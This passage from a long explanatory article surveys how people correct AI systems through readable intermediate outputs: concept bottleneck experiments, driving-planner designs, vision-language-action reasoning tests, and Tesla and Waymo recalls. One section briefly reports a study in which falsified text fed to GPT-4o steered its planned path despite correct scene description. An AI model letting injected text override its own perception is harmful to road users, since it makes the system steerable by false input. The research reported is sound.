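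On birds, the penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model with unrounded scores from 70.8% to 72.7%, and cut one measure of leakage from 4.69 to 2.01. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as Galliamov and colleagues corrected more groups of concepts, whereas without it accuracy dipped partway through. But the penalty doesn't make up for missing concepts. When they removed the most informative half of the concepts, the leakage score was still 13.26 with the penalty, compared with 16.29 without it.

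Some researchers think the goal should be working corrections, whether or not information leaks. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmless and recommends training the model to answer well when all its concepts have their true values. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues point out that users will rarely check every concept. They trained bird models with 50 concepts and a side channel, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

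After training for the fully corrected case, correcting all 50 concepts no longer raised the average penalty for wrong answers. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. A half-corrected list can be a combination that was absent from f's training, like the accurate but unusual word lists that the photo captioner handled badly. Verghese and colleagues then changed the training to also penalise any single correction that made the answer worse. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst harm, already small, by 92.6%. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

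### Corrections on ImageNet

Most of these experiments used small datasets. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on all 50,000 test images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their classifier scores each image and each class name on 4,751 concepts proposed by a language model, then chooses the class whose scores best match the image's. Each correction added a fixed amount to the image's score for every concept labelled as present.

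| | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Accuracy after correction | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 41.08% | 60.67% |
| Right answers made wrong | 2.67% | 9.92% |

On ImageNet, the corrections fixed about 3,750 wrong answers and made about 1,090 right answers wrong. On birds, they fixed about 830 and made about 440 wrong, or about one new error for every two fixed.

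Quadrupling the increase lowered ImageNet accuracy to 77.26%, below its starting point. Replacing all of an image's concept scores with ones and zeros from the labels turned 49.76% of the model's correct predictions into errors. Shi and colleagues attribute these errors to lost information about how strongly each concept appeared, inputs unlike any in training, and labels that missed concepts. A person who knows that a concept is present therefore still has to know how much to raise its score.

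These corrections used true concept labels, which no user would have, and the labels may have revealed the class. An object detector had produced them by searching each image only for the concepts listed for its true class. In a nearly identical model, deleting every concept not listed for the true class raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%. That deletion uses no information about the image beyond its class, yet it raised accuracy almost as much as the corrections did.

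Shi and colleagues also shuffled which concepts the labels referred to, and accuracy was then 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on birds. This suggests that the concept names matter, but shuffling also breaks the link to the true class, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Corrections by real people

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let people make the corrections. Across two studies, 705 participants each judged ten items, either emails that might be fraudulent or photographs of two species of sparrow. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were right.

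| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change the concepts added almost nothing on average. Over a third of the people who had this option never used it. With sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, the figures were 22% and 9%.

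Changing even 5% of the correct values can do more harm than good if most values are correct to begin with. If 90 of 100 values are correct, changing 5% of those and 33% of the ten wrong ones introduces 4.5 errors and fixes only 3.3. Some of these changes may have been experiments to see how the model responded, but simulations that assume every correction is right clearly overstate what users will achieve.

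People who did use the option were right about sparrows 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. Those who used it may simply have been more motivated, though Bogani and colleagues note that the email study showed no such gain.

A program can suggest which concepts to check first. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) replaced f with a set of small decision trees and used them to find the concepts that matter most for a particular image. They tested this method on a version of the bird photographs with different backgrounds in training and testing. After corrections to seven small groups of concepts, the trees were as accurate as a linear f was after corrections to 30. Before any corrections, however, the trees were 3.9 percentage points less accurate than the linear f.

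### What the concept layer costs

Koh and colleagues needed a label for every concept in every training image, or more than 360,000 labels for the knee images. They argue that this can be worthwhile in medicine, where a doctor has to look at each image anyway. A model trained with concept labels on only about a quarter of the knee images matched an ordinary network trained on all of them.

The bird labels were so inconsistent that Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A bird photographed from behind can therefore have the label "striped chest", so Bogani and colleagues had to check their sparrow photographs by hand.

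Automatic labels are cheaper but have weaknesses. Human checkers confirmed 90.7% of the concepts that Shi and colleagues' detector found in images, but the detector was poor at actions and relations. It accepted 97% of phrases that named the right things but the wrong action, such as a dog resting beside a frisbee when the image showed the dog jumping for it.

The reduction in accuracy from using a concept layer varies widely. Shi and colleagues' model was 2.0 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than a plain classifier built on the same underlying network, and 9.5 points less accurate on birds. In Galliamov and colleagues' tests on birds, an end-to-end network was right 91.9% of the time, and the best concept model 77.8%. A concept layer can improve accuracy when conditions change. On the photographs with altered backgrounds, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 62.7%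 of the birds and their best concept models 48.2%, because the ordinary network had learned to associate each species with its background.

Laguna and colleagues avoid most of the labelling by starting from an ordinary network that has already been trained. Using a small set of images with concept labels, they train a probe, a simple model that estimates the concepts from the network's internal state. When a user corrects a concept, a program searches for a nearby internal state from which the probe would estimate the corrected value, and the network computes its prediction from that state. They also train the network further so that it responds better to corrections. Koh and colleagues had doubted that anyone could change a single concept inside an ordinary network. Their probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the concept models.

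### From overrides to standing patches

All the corrections so far are overrides, so none of them helps with the next image. The easiest target for a standing patch is a linear f, which gives each class k the score

sₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ cⱼ,

with one weight for each pair of class and concept. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat snow as evidence for "wolf" because most wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Setting that one weight to zero removes the snow concept's contribution to "wolf" in every later image.

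*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023) made such edits possible in networks that had no concept layer. The method leaves the network unchanged and trains a concept layer and a classifier on its final internal features. But Galliamov and colleagues point out that these models typically need an additional path around the concepts to match the original network's accuracy. Information about snow could still reach the answer by that path after someone had set the snow concept's weight to zero.

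Shi and colleagues corrected a classifier that sometimes mistook a barber chair for a barbershop because the concept "a customer" had a higher value for "barbershop". They traced the difference to the language model that had supplied the values, which rated "a customer" as more similar to "barbershop" than to "barber chair". Making the two values equal corrected five of 100 test images but caused two others to be misclassified. The values are tied to class names rather than individual images, so the change would also apply to all later images. They did not report its effect on the rest of the 50,000 test images.

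*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that stores past overrides and reapplies them to new images that resemble the old ones, so a doctor might need to correct a recurring mistake only a few times. Because the resemblance depends on the network's features, it can be hard to know in advance which images a stored correction will affect. A correction that was right for one patient could be wrongly applied to another whose X-ray only looks similar.

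## Driving research: perception outputs that the planner reads or ignores

Driving software usually has more named values than a concept bottleneck model. These include boxes around vehicles, lane lines, the colour of a traffic light and the expected paths of pedestrians. Engineers can watch all of these on a screen. Whether changing one would change the car's path depends on how the parts of the system are connected.

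### One missed cone in four designs

The classical driving stack has four stages. Perception turns camera and laser data into a list of objects and a description of the road. Prediction estimates where each object will move, planning chooses a path and speed, and control computes the steering, throttle and brake commands.

Suppose the detector misses a traffic cone in the lane. The planner receives an object list without the cone, and the car drives into it. An engineer who replays the recording in a simulator can add the cone to the list and check that the planner steers round it. To fix the problem lastingly, the engineer retrains the detector with more pictures of cones. Retraining can affect the car's path only through the object list, so the engineer can run the old and new detectors on many recordings and examine only the places where their lists differ.

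A second design keeps the modules but trains them together. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes UniAD, a well-known example from 2023. UniAD's planner mainly uses the other modules' internal features rather than their finished outputs, so adding a box for the cone would change the display but not the planner's proposed path. A separate step then moves that path away from areas the system expects to be occupied. In principle, an engineer could mark the cone's position as occupied, and this step would move the path away from it.

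PARA-Drive, developed at Nvidia, is a parallel design in which all modules read a shared grid of learned features covering the ground around the car. No module reads another's output, so neither a box nor an occupancy mark would reach the planner. Engineers could train the system on more labelled cones, but this would change features that every module uses, and the planner might still not respond to cones.

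The last design is a single network that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. Chen and colleagues trace it to ALVINN, which steered a vehicle in 1988 using a camera and a laser range finder. Because such a network produces no object list, engineers can't easily tell whether it missed the cone or detected it and steered badly. They can train it on recordings of people driving around cones, or add a separate check on its output.

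### Switching off the named outputs

Weng and colleagues started from UniAD and removed and added connections one at a time to find out which ones the planner needs. They compared the planned paths with recordings of human drivers and counted how often a planned position overlapped another road user. UniAD's occupancy step would have let an engineer correct the path through a readable output, but removing only that step cut the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%. The step had often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects.

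In another experiment, the planner received information from one other module instead of the shared features. The table shows the collision rate and the average distance from the human path. With no information about its surroundings, the planner had a collision rate of 5.88% and an average distance of 4.66 m.

| Source of information | Finished output | Internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Object motion | 0.97%, 1.10 m | 0.14%, 0.54 m |
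| Road map | 1.22%, 1.59 m | 0.20%, 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85%, 3.26 m | 0.38%, 0.78 m |

The finished outputs helped a great deal, but the internal features helped much more. A planner that read object boxes had about seven times the collision rate of one that read the features behind them. Boxes are much easier for a person to edit, so in this test, choosing the editable layer meant accepting many more collisions.

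When the planner used only the shared features, its collision rate was 0.20% and its distance was 0.57 m, so Weng and colleagues built PARA-Drive to plan from those features alone. Its operators can switch off the object, map and occupancy outputs while the car drives without changing the planned path. Switching them off makes the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

Leaving the modules out of training, however, made the plans worse. Without motion prediction, the collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.60%, and the share of planned positions off the road rose from 0.32% to 4.05%. Without mapping, the car planned to be in the wrong lane 3.03% of the time instead of 1.20%. Training on object and map labels therefore helps the network learn useful features, much as training on phoneme labels did for some speech recognisers. After training, the outputs help people inspect the system, but people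 cannot use them to change the planned path.

These were open-loop tests, in which the plans never move the car and small errors can't build up. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that such tests can be badly misleading. On their benchmark, planners that matched human paths more closely tended to drive worse when they controlled a simulated car.

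### A detected car that the planner hit

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, ran a closed-loop test, where the planner controls the car. He left UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with sixteen textbook methods that read the perception system's named outputs, including detected objects, their predicted paths and the drivable area. The best method first searches for a path of drivable arcs that avoids stationary objects. It then adjusts the path and speed, comparing the car's position at each moment with the predicted positions of moving objects.

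In one scenario, UniAD detects a stationary car 20 metres ahead. Its planner drives into the car after four seconds, while the textbook planner goes round it. Over 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the textbook planner 13 times. Over all 436 scenarios, switching to the textbook planner raised the average driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

The substitution also helps locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine which part caused the crash.

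Reading the named outputs therefore didn't make driving worse here, and the textbook planner would probably respond to a cone added to the object list. But only nine of the sixteen methods beat UniAD's planner, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to pass a stationary car. The best textbook planner did no better than UniAD's when other cars steered towards it, because their predicted paths didn't include the swerve.

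### A planner made for perfect perception

*DriveAdapter* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) connected a strong learned planner to a strong perception network through a map that people can read. The planner had learned by trial and error in CARLA, a driving simulator, which gave it the true positions of roads, vehicles and traffic signals on an overhead map. On a standard set of long routes, the planner scored 74.2 out of 100 with the true maps but only 8.9 with maps predicted from camera and laser data. With the predicted maps, the car still completed 93.2% of its routes on average, but with many more collisions and traffic violations.

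The planner was trained only on perfect maps, but the predicted maps had blurred or incomplete vehicles and lanes and sometimes showed the wrong traffic light. The retinal system's second network, by contrast, was trained on predicted maps.

The map in this failed combination was a nearly ideal place to correct the system. It was the planner's only source of information about its surroundings, so replacing every predicted map with a true one would have brought the score back to 74.2, though no person can correct a stream of maps while a car is moving.

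Jia and colleagues instead kept the planner unchanged and inserted small networks, called adapters, after its layers. Each adapter combines the planner's features with raw features from the perception network, and learns to produce the features that the planner would have computed from the true map. This raised the score to 61.7, compared with 34.8 when the adapters did not receive the raw features.

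Much of the improvement thus depended on information that bypassed the map. A cone drawn on the map might now have less effect on the path, though Jia and colleagues did not test this. The map was still useful for diagnosis. When they trained on about ten times as much data, they could see that most of the further improvement came from better detection of red lights.

### The target-point shortcut

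People also choose some of a driving system's inputs, and these inputs can cause faults. Many systems in CARLA receive target points, which mark the route with positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared target points with simple commands such as "turn right". The system tested completed 84% of its routes on average with target points, compared with 56% with commands.

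The improvement came from a shortcut. The network learned to steer towards the nearest target point because the human-designed driving program that supplied its training examples always drove through these points. If the car drifted out of its lane, steering towards the next point brought it back to the centre. But if the next point lay beyond a bend, the car could head straight for it and cut across the oncoming lane.

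In one such case, the system predicted the road map accurately, but its path did not follow the road. Again, the planner did not read the map. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the network lost information about where things were when it averaged its features over the whole scene before choosing a path. They replaced the averaging with a mechanism that preserves positions. Route completion rose to 93%, and collisions with stationary objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras reduced these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

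The network followed the target points so closely that an engineer could probably have stopped it from cutting a particular corner by adding a point at the bend. Fixing the problem in general required a different network and new training.

### When the car gives a reason

Many recent driving systems are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write a description or a reason, and output a path. A person could correct the car by writing "there is a cone in the lane, so nudge left" only if the path depends on the text, and in some designs it doesn't. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 survey, notes that the text and the path may both come from the same visual features, in which case the text may only explain the action afterwards.

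Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models whose path calculation does depend on the text or on features derived from it. They edited a model's written reason, left the images alone and had the model compute a new path. One edit, for example, changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and moved the obstacle to the other side. Since any rewording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

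effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path),

where D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when the camera images were blank. All figures are in metres.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
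| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The presence of text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, and its largest response was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. The distances also don't show whether the path moved in the direction of the new instruction, as an override would require.

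Manalu and colleagues then compared unedited reasons with the accompanying paths. When AutoVLA's text described going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, about chance. The end of the path may be a poor measure of small manoeuvres, since a car can nudge left on a road that bends right. AutoVLA's text therefore predicts its direction fairly well, but editing it is a poor way to change that direction. Both text and path presumably reflect the same images and driving instructions.

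*CausalDriveBench*, by Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), includes a similar test on a single scene, where contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path. Manalu and colleagues found a modest effect when averaging over many scenes, which is better evidence. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how accurately a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it predicted the car's path (r = −0.1).

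Text that people supply can influence a model's planned path more than text the model writes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), researchers falsified some of the text that accompanied the images. OpenAI's GPT-4o still described the scene correctly, but the path it planned followed the false text. The supplied text had become a shortcut, as the target points had.

### Rules that check the planned path

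Engineers can also leave a learned planner as it is and check each path before the car follows it. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, did this at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Their rules reject a path if:

- it exceeds limits on acceleration, curvature or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes);
- it runs a red light or stop sign, violates the right of way or leaves the drivable surface;
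- it comes too close to an obstacle or to another road user's predicted position.

If a path fails, the program generates alternatives that keep a set speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards any that fail the same checks and chooses the one closest to the learned path.

In simulation, this reduced collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. It also increased cases of unusually slow driving from 213.9 to 277.0 per 1,000 miles. During more than 150 miles of supervised driving in San Francisco, the fallback controlled the car about 7.9% of the time. In one simulated failure, the learned planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, leaving no comfortable alternative.

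These rules use the detected obstacles directly, so adding the missing cone to the list would make them reject a path through it, even if the learned planner ignored the cone. If nobody adds the cone, the rules can't reject that path because of it.

Rules can also do the planning. Dauner and colleagues tested planners on nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of real driving. One was the Intelligent Driver Model, then over twenty years old, which sets the car's acceleration by

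dv/dt = a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²).

Here v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. The constants a and δ set the maximum acceleration and how it falls off near the target speed. People can adjust the car's behavior through each constant. Raising s\*, for example, makes the car keep further back wherever it follows another. In tests where other traffic reacted to the car, this rule scored 77 out of 100 and the best learned planner scored 72. Dauner and colleagues then extended the rule to simulate 15 candidate paths, choose the best and brake hard if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds. This version, PDM-Closed, scored 92.

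All these planners received perfect perception and a detailed map, and Jia and colleagues' experiment shows how important that advantage is. Learned planners have also improved since. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving among copies of itself in simulation.

Mosaic applies the same check to the paths proposed by PDM-Closed and by FlowDrive\*, a mainly learned planner. The check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds if other road users kept their present speed and direction. If both paths pass, a scoring rule chooses between them. If neither passes, the car makes an emergency stop. Mosaic records which path it rejected and why.

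On 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, the combination caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. Each planner alone, with its original check, caused 25. FlowDrive\* alone under the shared check caused 15, so adding the second planner did not reduce collisions further, but it raised the driving score from 93.37 to 94.18. Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 remaining collisions to benchmark flaws that made them unavoidable for any planner, such as scenarios that begin with the car already in a collision.

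Checks have a smaller effect in some other tests. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that adjusts a learned planner's path and tests it for overlap with other objects. Over 220 routes with a planner called VAD, collisions fell from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, but the total fell only from 117 to 97 because the cars also drove further. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the overlap test raised collisions from 10 to 17, with almost no change in distance driven.

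The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that practical end-to-end systems will need such checks while they run. It also notes that most public evidence for their safety still consists of better benchmark results, not formal guarantees.

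## Driving on public roads: repairs at Tesla and Waymo

Companies with cars on public roads publish much less about their software than researchers do. But US law requires them to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect, even if the remedy is a software update. These reports give dates, the number of vehicles recalled, and a short description of the fault and repair. Tesla and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, have each filed several. Both have replaced much of their hand-written driving code with learned networks.

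### Two ways to stop a rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla began testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. One feature let the car roll slowly through some junctions where every road has a stop sign. Tesla's recall report of January 2022 lists the conditions. The car could roll through if:

- the feature was on in the car's settings;
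- the car was approaching at less than 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
- visibility was good enough;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to switch the feature off in all 53,822 cars that had the software. It sent the change over the air and said it knew of no crashes.

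Each condition is a named quantity that people chose, and the repair made one condition permanently false. The feature was very well suited to targeted correction because an engineer could tell beforehand that the cars would behave differently only at all-way stops where the other conditions held.

The fault was also unusually easy to remove because Tesla had programmed the behaviour deliberately. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same family of software because they could go straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution, or pass a stop sign without fully stopping. Although the software included hand-written code, nobody had written a feature for any of these behaviours that Tesla could switch off. Tesla instead promised an update to improve how the software handled such situations.

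FSD version 12 reached customers in early 2024. Tesla's release notes describe its city-driving software as a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips, "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Elon Musk had broadcast a drive with a test version in August 2023. At one junction the car started to move on a red light, and Musk had to intervene. He said the remedy was to train the network on more video of such traffic lights. He also said people rarely come to a complete stop at stop signs, so Tesla had to seek out recordings of drivers who did.

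A network that imitates ordinary drivers can thus learn the rolling stop without anyone programming it. To remove it, engineers have to change the mix of training examples. If, for illustration, one clip in 200 showed a complete stop, engineers who wanted 5,000 such clips would have to search a million. Many of those drivers would have stopped because another car was coming, so the network might learn to stop fully only when there is cross traffic. The engineers would also have to find complete stops at empty junctions, then test whether the new clips had made the car hesitant elsewhere. Tesla has not published how many clips such a repair takes, how often it works or what else it changes.

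### Tesla's argument against rules

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI software, defended the end-to-end design in a post on X in October 2025. He gave the example of a large puddle on a two-lane road, which the car can drive through or avoid by briefly entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on how far the driver can see, whether anyone is coming and how bad the puddle looks. Recordings of human drivers already contain such judgements, which Elluswamy argued are extremely hard to write as code.

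In Elluswamy's second example, some chickens are about to cross the road, while some geese are just sitting in it. A perception part that passes on only "bird", with a position and a speed, discards the difference that the planner needs. The overturned lorry also lacked a label, but here it would be hard even to say what the new label should be. Elluswamy added that Tesla's network can still produce readable outputs, such as objects and traffic signals, which engineers can inspect. Nvidia's PARA-Drive had such outputs too, and switching them off didn't change its path.

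The argument is convincing for puddles and geese but less so for traffic lights. The rule for a red light is short, and every human driver has learned it. It has exceptions, such as a police officer waving cars through, but a check that rejects paths across a red light doesn't need rules for puddles. Elluswamy gives good reasons not to write the whole driving system as rules, but they don't settle whether adding a few rules around a learned system would make some faults easier to fix.

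### The federal investigation of FSD

NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD in October 2025. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light at a junction and hit another vehicle. Other owners complained that FSD misread traffic lights or didn't stop fully for them, and that Tesla had neither fixed nor acknowledged the problem. NHTSA also planned to examine how the cars behave at railway crossings.

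According to NHTSA's opening summary, several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla had since taken action to address the problem there. So Tesla apparently has some way to correct behaviour at a particular place. It could be a map entry, training clips from that junction or something else, and these would differ greatly in effort and side effects.

By December 2025 NHTSA had counted about 80 violations in a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which it decides whether to look further. Reports of similar behaviour continued in 2026. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, although it may have been Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, rather than FSD. In October 2026 NHTSA was also reviewing a petition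 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency put the robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

These counts can't show whether faults became harder to fix after the change to end-to-end driving. The investigation covers FSD in general, including cars with older versions, and more driving produces more reports even if the software improves. A fair test would compare the rate of one kind of error before and after a repair, such as the number of times cars started on red per thousand red lights.

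### Waymo's learned core and structured outputs

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, sets out a design with two encoders and a decoder, which Waymo describes as neither modular nor purely end-to-end. One encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It outputs objects, their attributes and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what the network has learned about the scene). The other encoder is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for unusual situations. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is clear, the model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. The decoder uses the outputs of both encoders to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.

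The parts of Waymo's model pass embeddings to one another and are trained together. The model also produces what Waymo calls "structured representations", which include objects and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these to check planned paths while the car drives, to run simulations and to score driving during training. A separate validation layer on the car checks each path.

In the earlier notation, the path is y = f(c, r), where c is the structured description and r the embeddings. The validation layer computes something like v(c, y), which accepts or rejects the path. If an engineer could mark a lane as closed in c, the decoder might still output a path into it because r represents an open road, but the validation layer could reject that path. Whether it would do so depends on its rules, which Waymo hasn't published. Waymo also doesn't say how much the decoder relies on c.

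Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, explains why the company moved away from separate modules. It calls the old arrangement, with one part for pedestrians, another for cars and another for green lights, "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors", a preference Sutton would share. But it rejects a network that goes directly from pixels to steering, because people can't easily understand how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo's validation layer, itself partly learned, checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws.

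Waymo's routine for correcting bad driving also resembles Tesla's more than their architectures might suggest. A model called the Critic finds poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them, and tests the result in simulation before release. The structured outputs help Waymo find and check faults, but by its own account it usually repairs them with more training.

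### Why the cars drove past school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually specific explanation.

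Waymo had designed its software not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then moved off to clear the path.

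The existing feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until the change to the predictions, which is an example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described. The case also lends some support to Elluswamy's argument, because "do not block a bus" and "stay stopped for a school bus" are both sensible, but someone failed to foresee that they would conflict.

Waymo's staff recorded the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October, and decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of the normal release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The correction kept the software from ranking the need to get out of the way above the need to remain stopped for a school bus. Waymo doesn't say whether its engineers edited a rule or retrained a network, though its description suggests a small, targeted change to a priority. The same release contained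 other changes to behaviour around school buses, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of this correction.

### Violations after the correction

The Austin Independent School District in Texas has an independent record from the cameras on its buses. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus just after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the pupil was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the update, because Waymo did not finish updating its fleet until 17 November.

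The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company announced a recall on 5 December but considered its recent corrections sufficient. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses, the last from 14 November, and of no collisions.

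Waymo and the district also held a data-collection day, at which Waymo could record the district's buses and their signals. This suggests that Waymo wanted better examples for perception or testing, in addition to the new priority. Violations in Austin still continued into January 2026, according to Education Week (2026), and the district repeated its request. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so at least some of Waymo's problems with school buses may predate the August release identified in the recall as the cause.

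The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described one of the January cases in a preliminary report of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a school bus had stopped in Austin with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

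The assistant's answer was an override in the sense used for concept bottleneck models, because a person supplied one named value and the car acted on it. The mechanism worked, but the person entered the wrong value, as some of Bogani and colleagues' participants had done, and that single error undid a correct stop.

Changing a priority in the software would not prevent this. Waymo could instead show the assistant a better view, train its staff differently, or have the car treat the assistant's two possible answers differently. The car could accept "yes, stay stopped" immediately, but require further evidence before accepting "no" while its own sensors detected what appeared to be a bus with its signals on. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating a violation on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and intends to recommend ways to prevent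 further violations.

### Did the school-bus repair work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall was an adequate remedy. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

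Most of the incidents happened after the repair, which is bad news for Waymo but a poor measure of how well the repair worked. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair may have been much longer, with more cars on the road. The incidents also have different causes. When a remote assistant gives a wrong answer, the service as a whole has failed, and passengers and pupils have every reason to count the incident, but it doesn't show that the new priority failed.

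A better figure would be

violations per encounter = (times a car illegally passed a stopped bus) / (times a car met a stopped bus),

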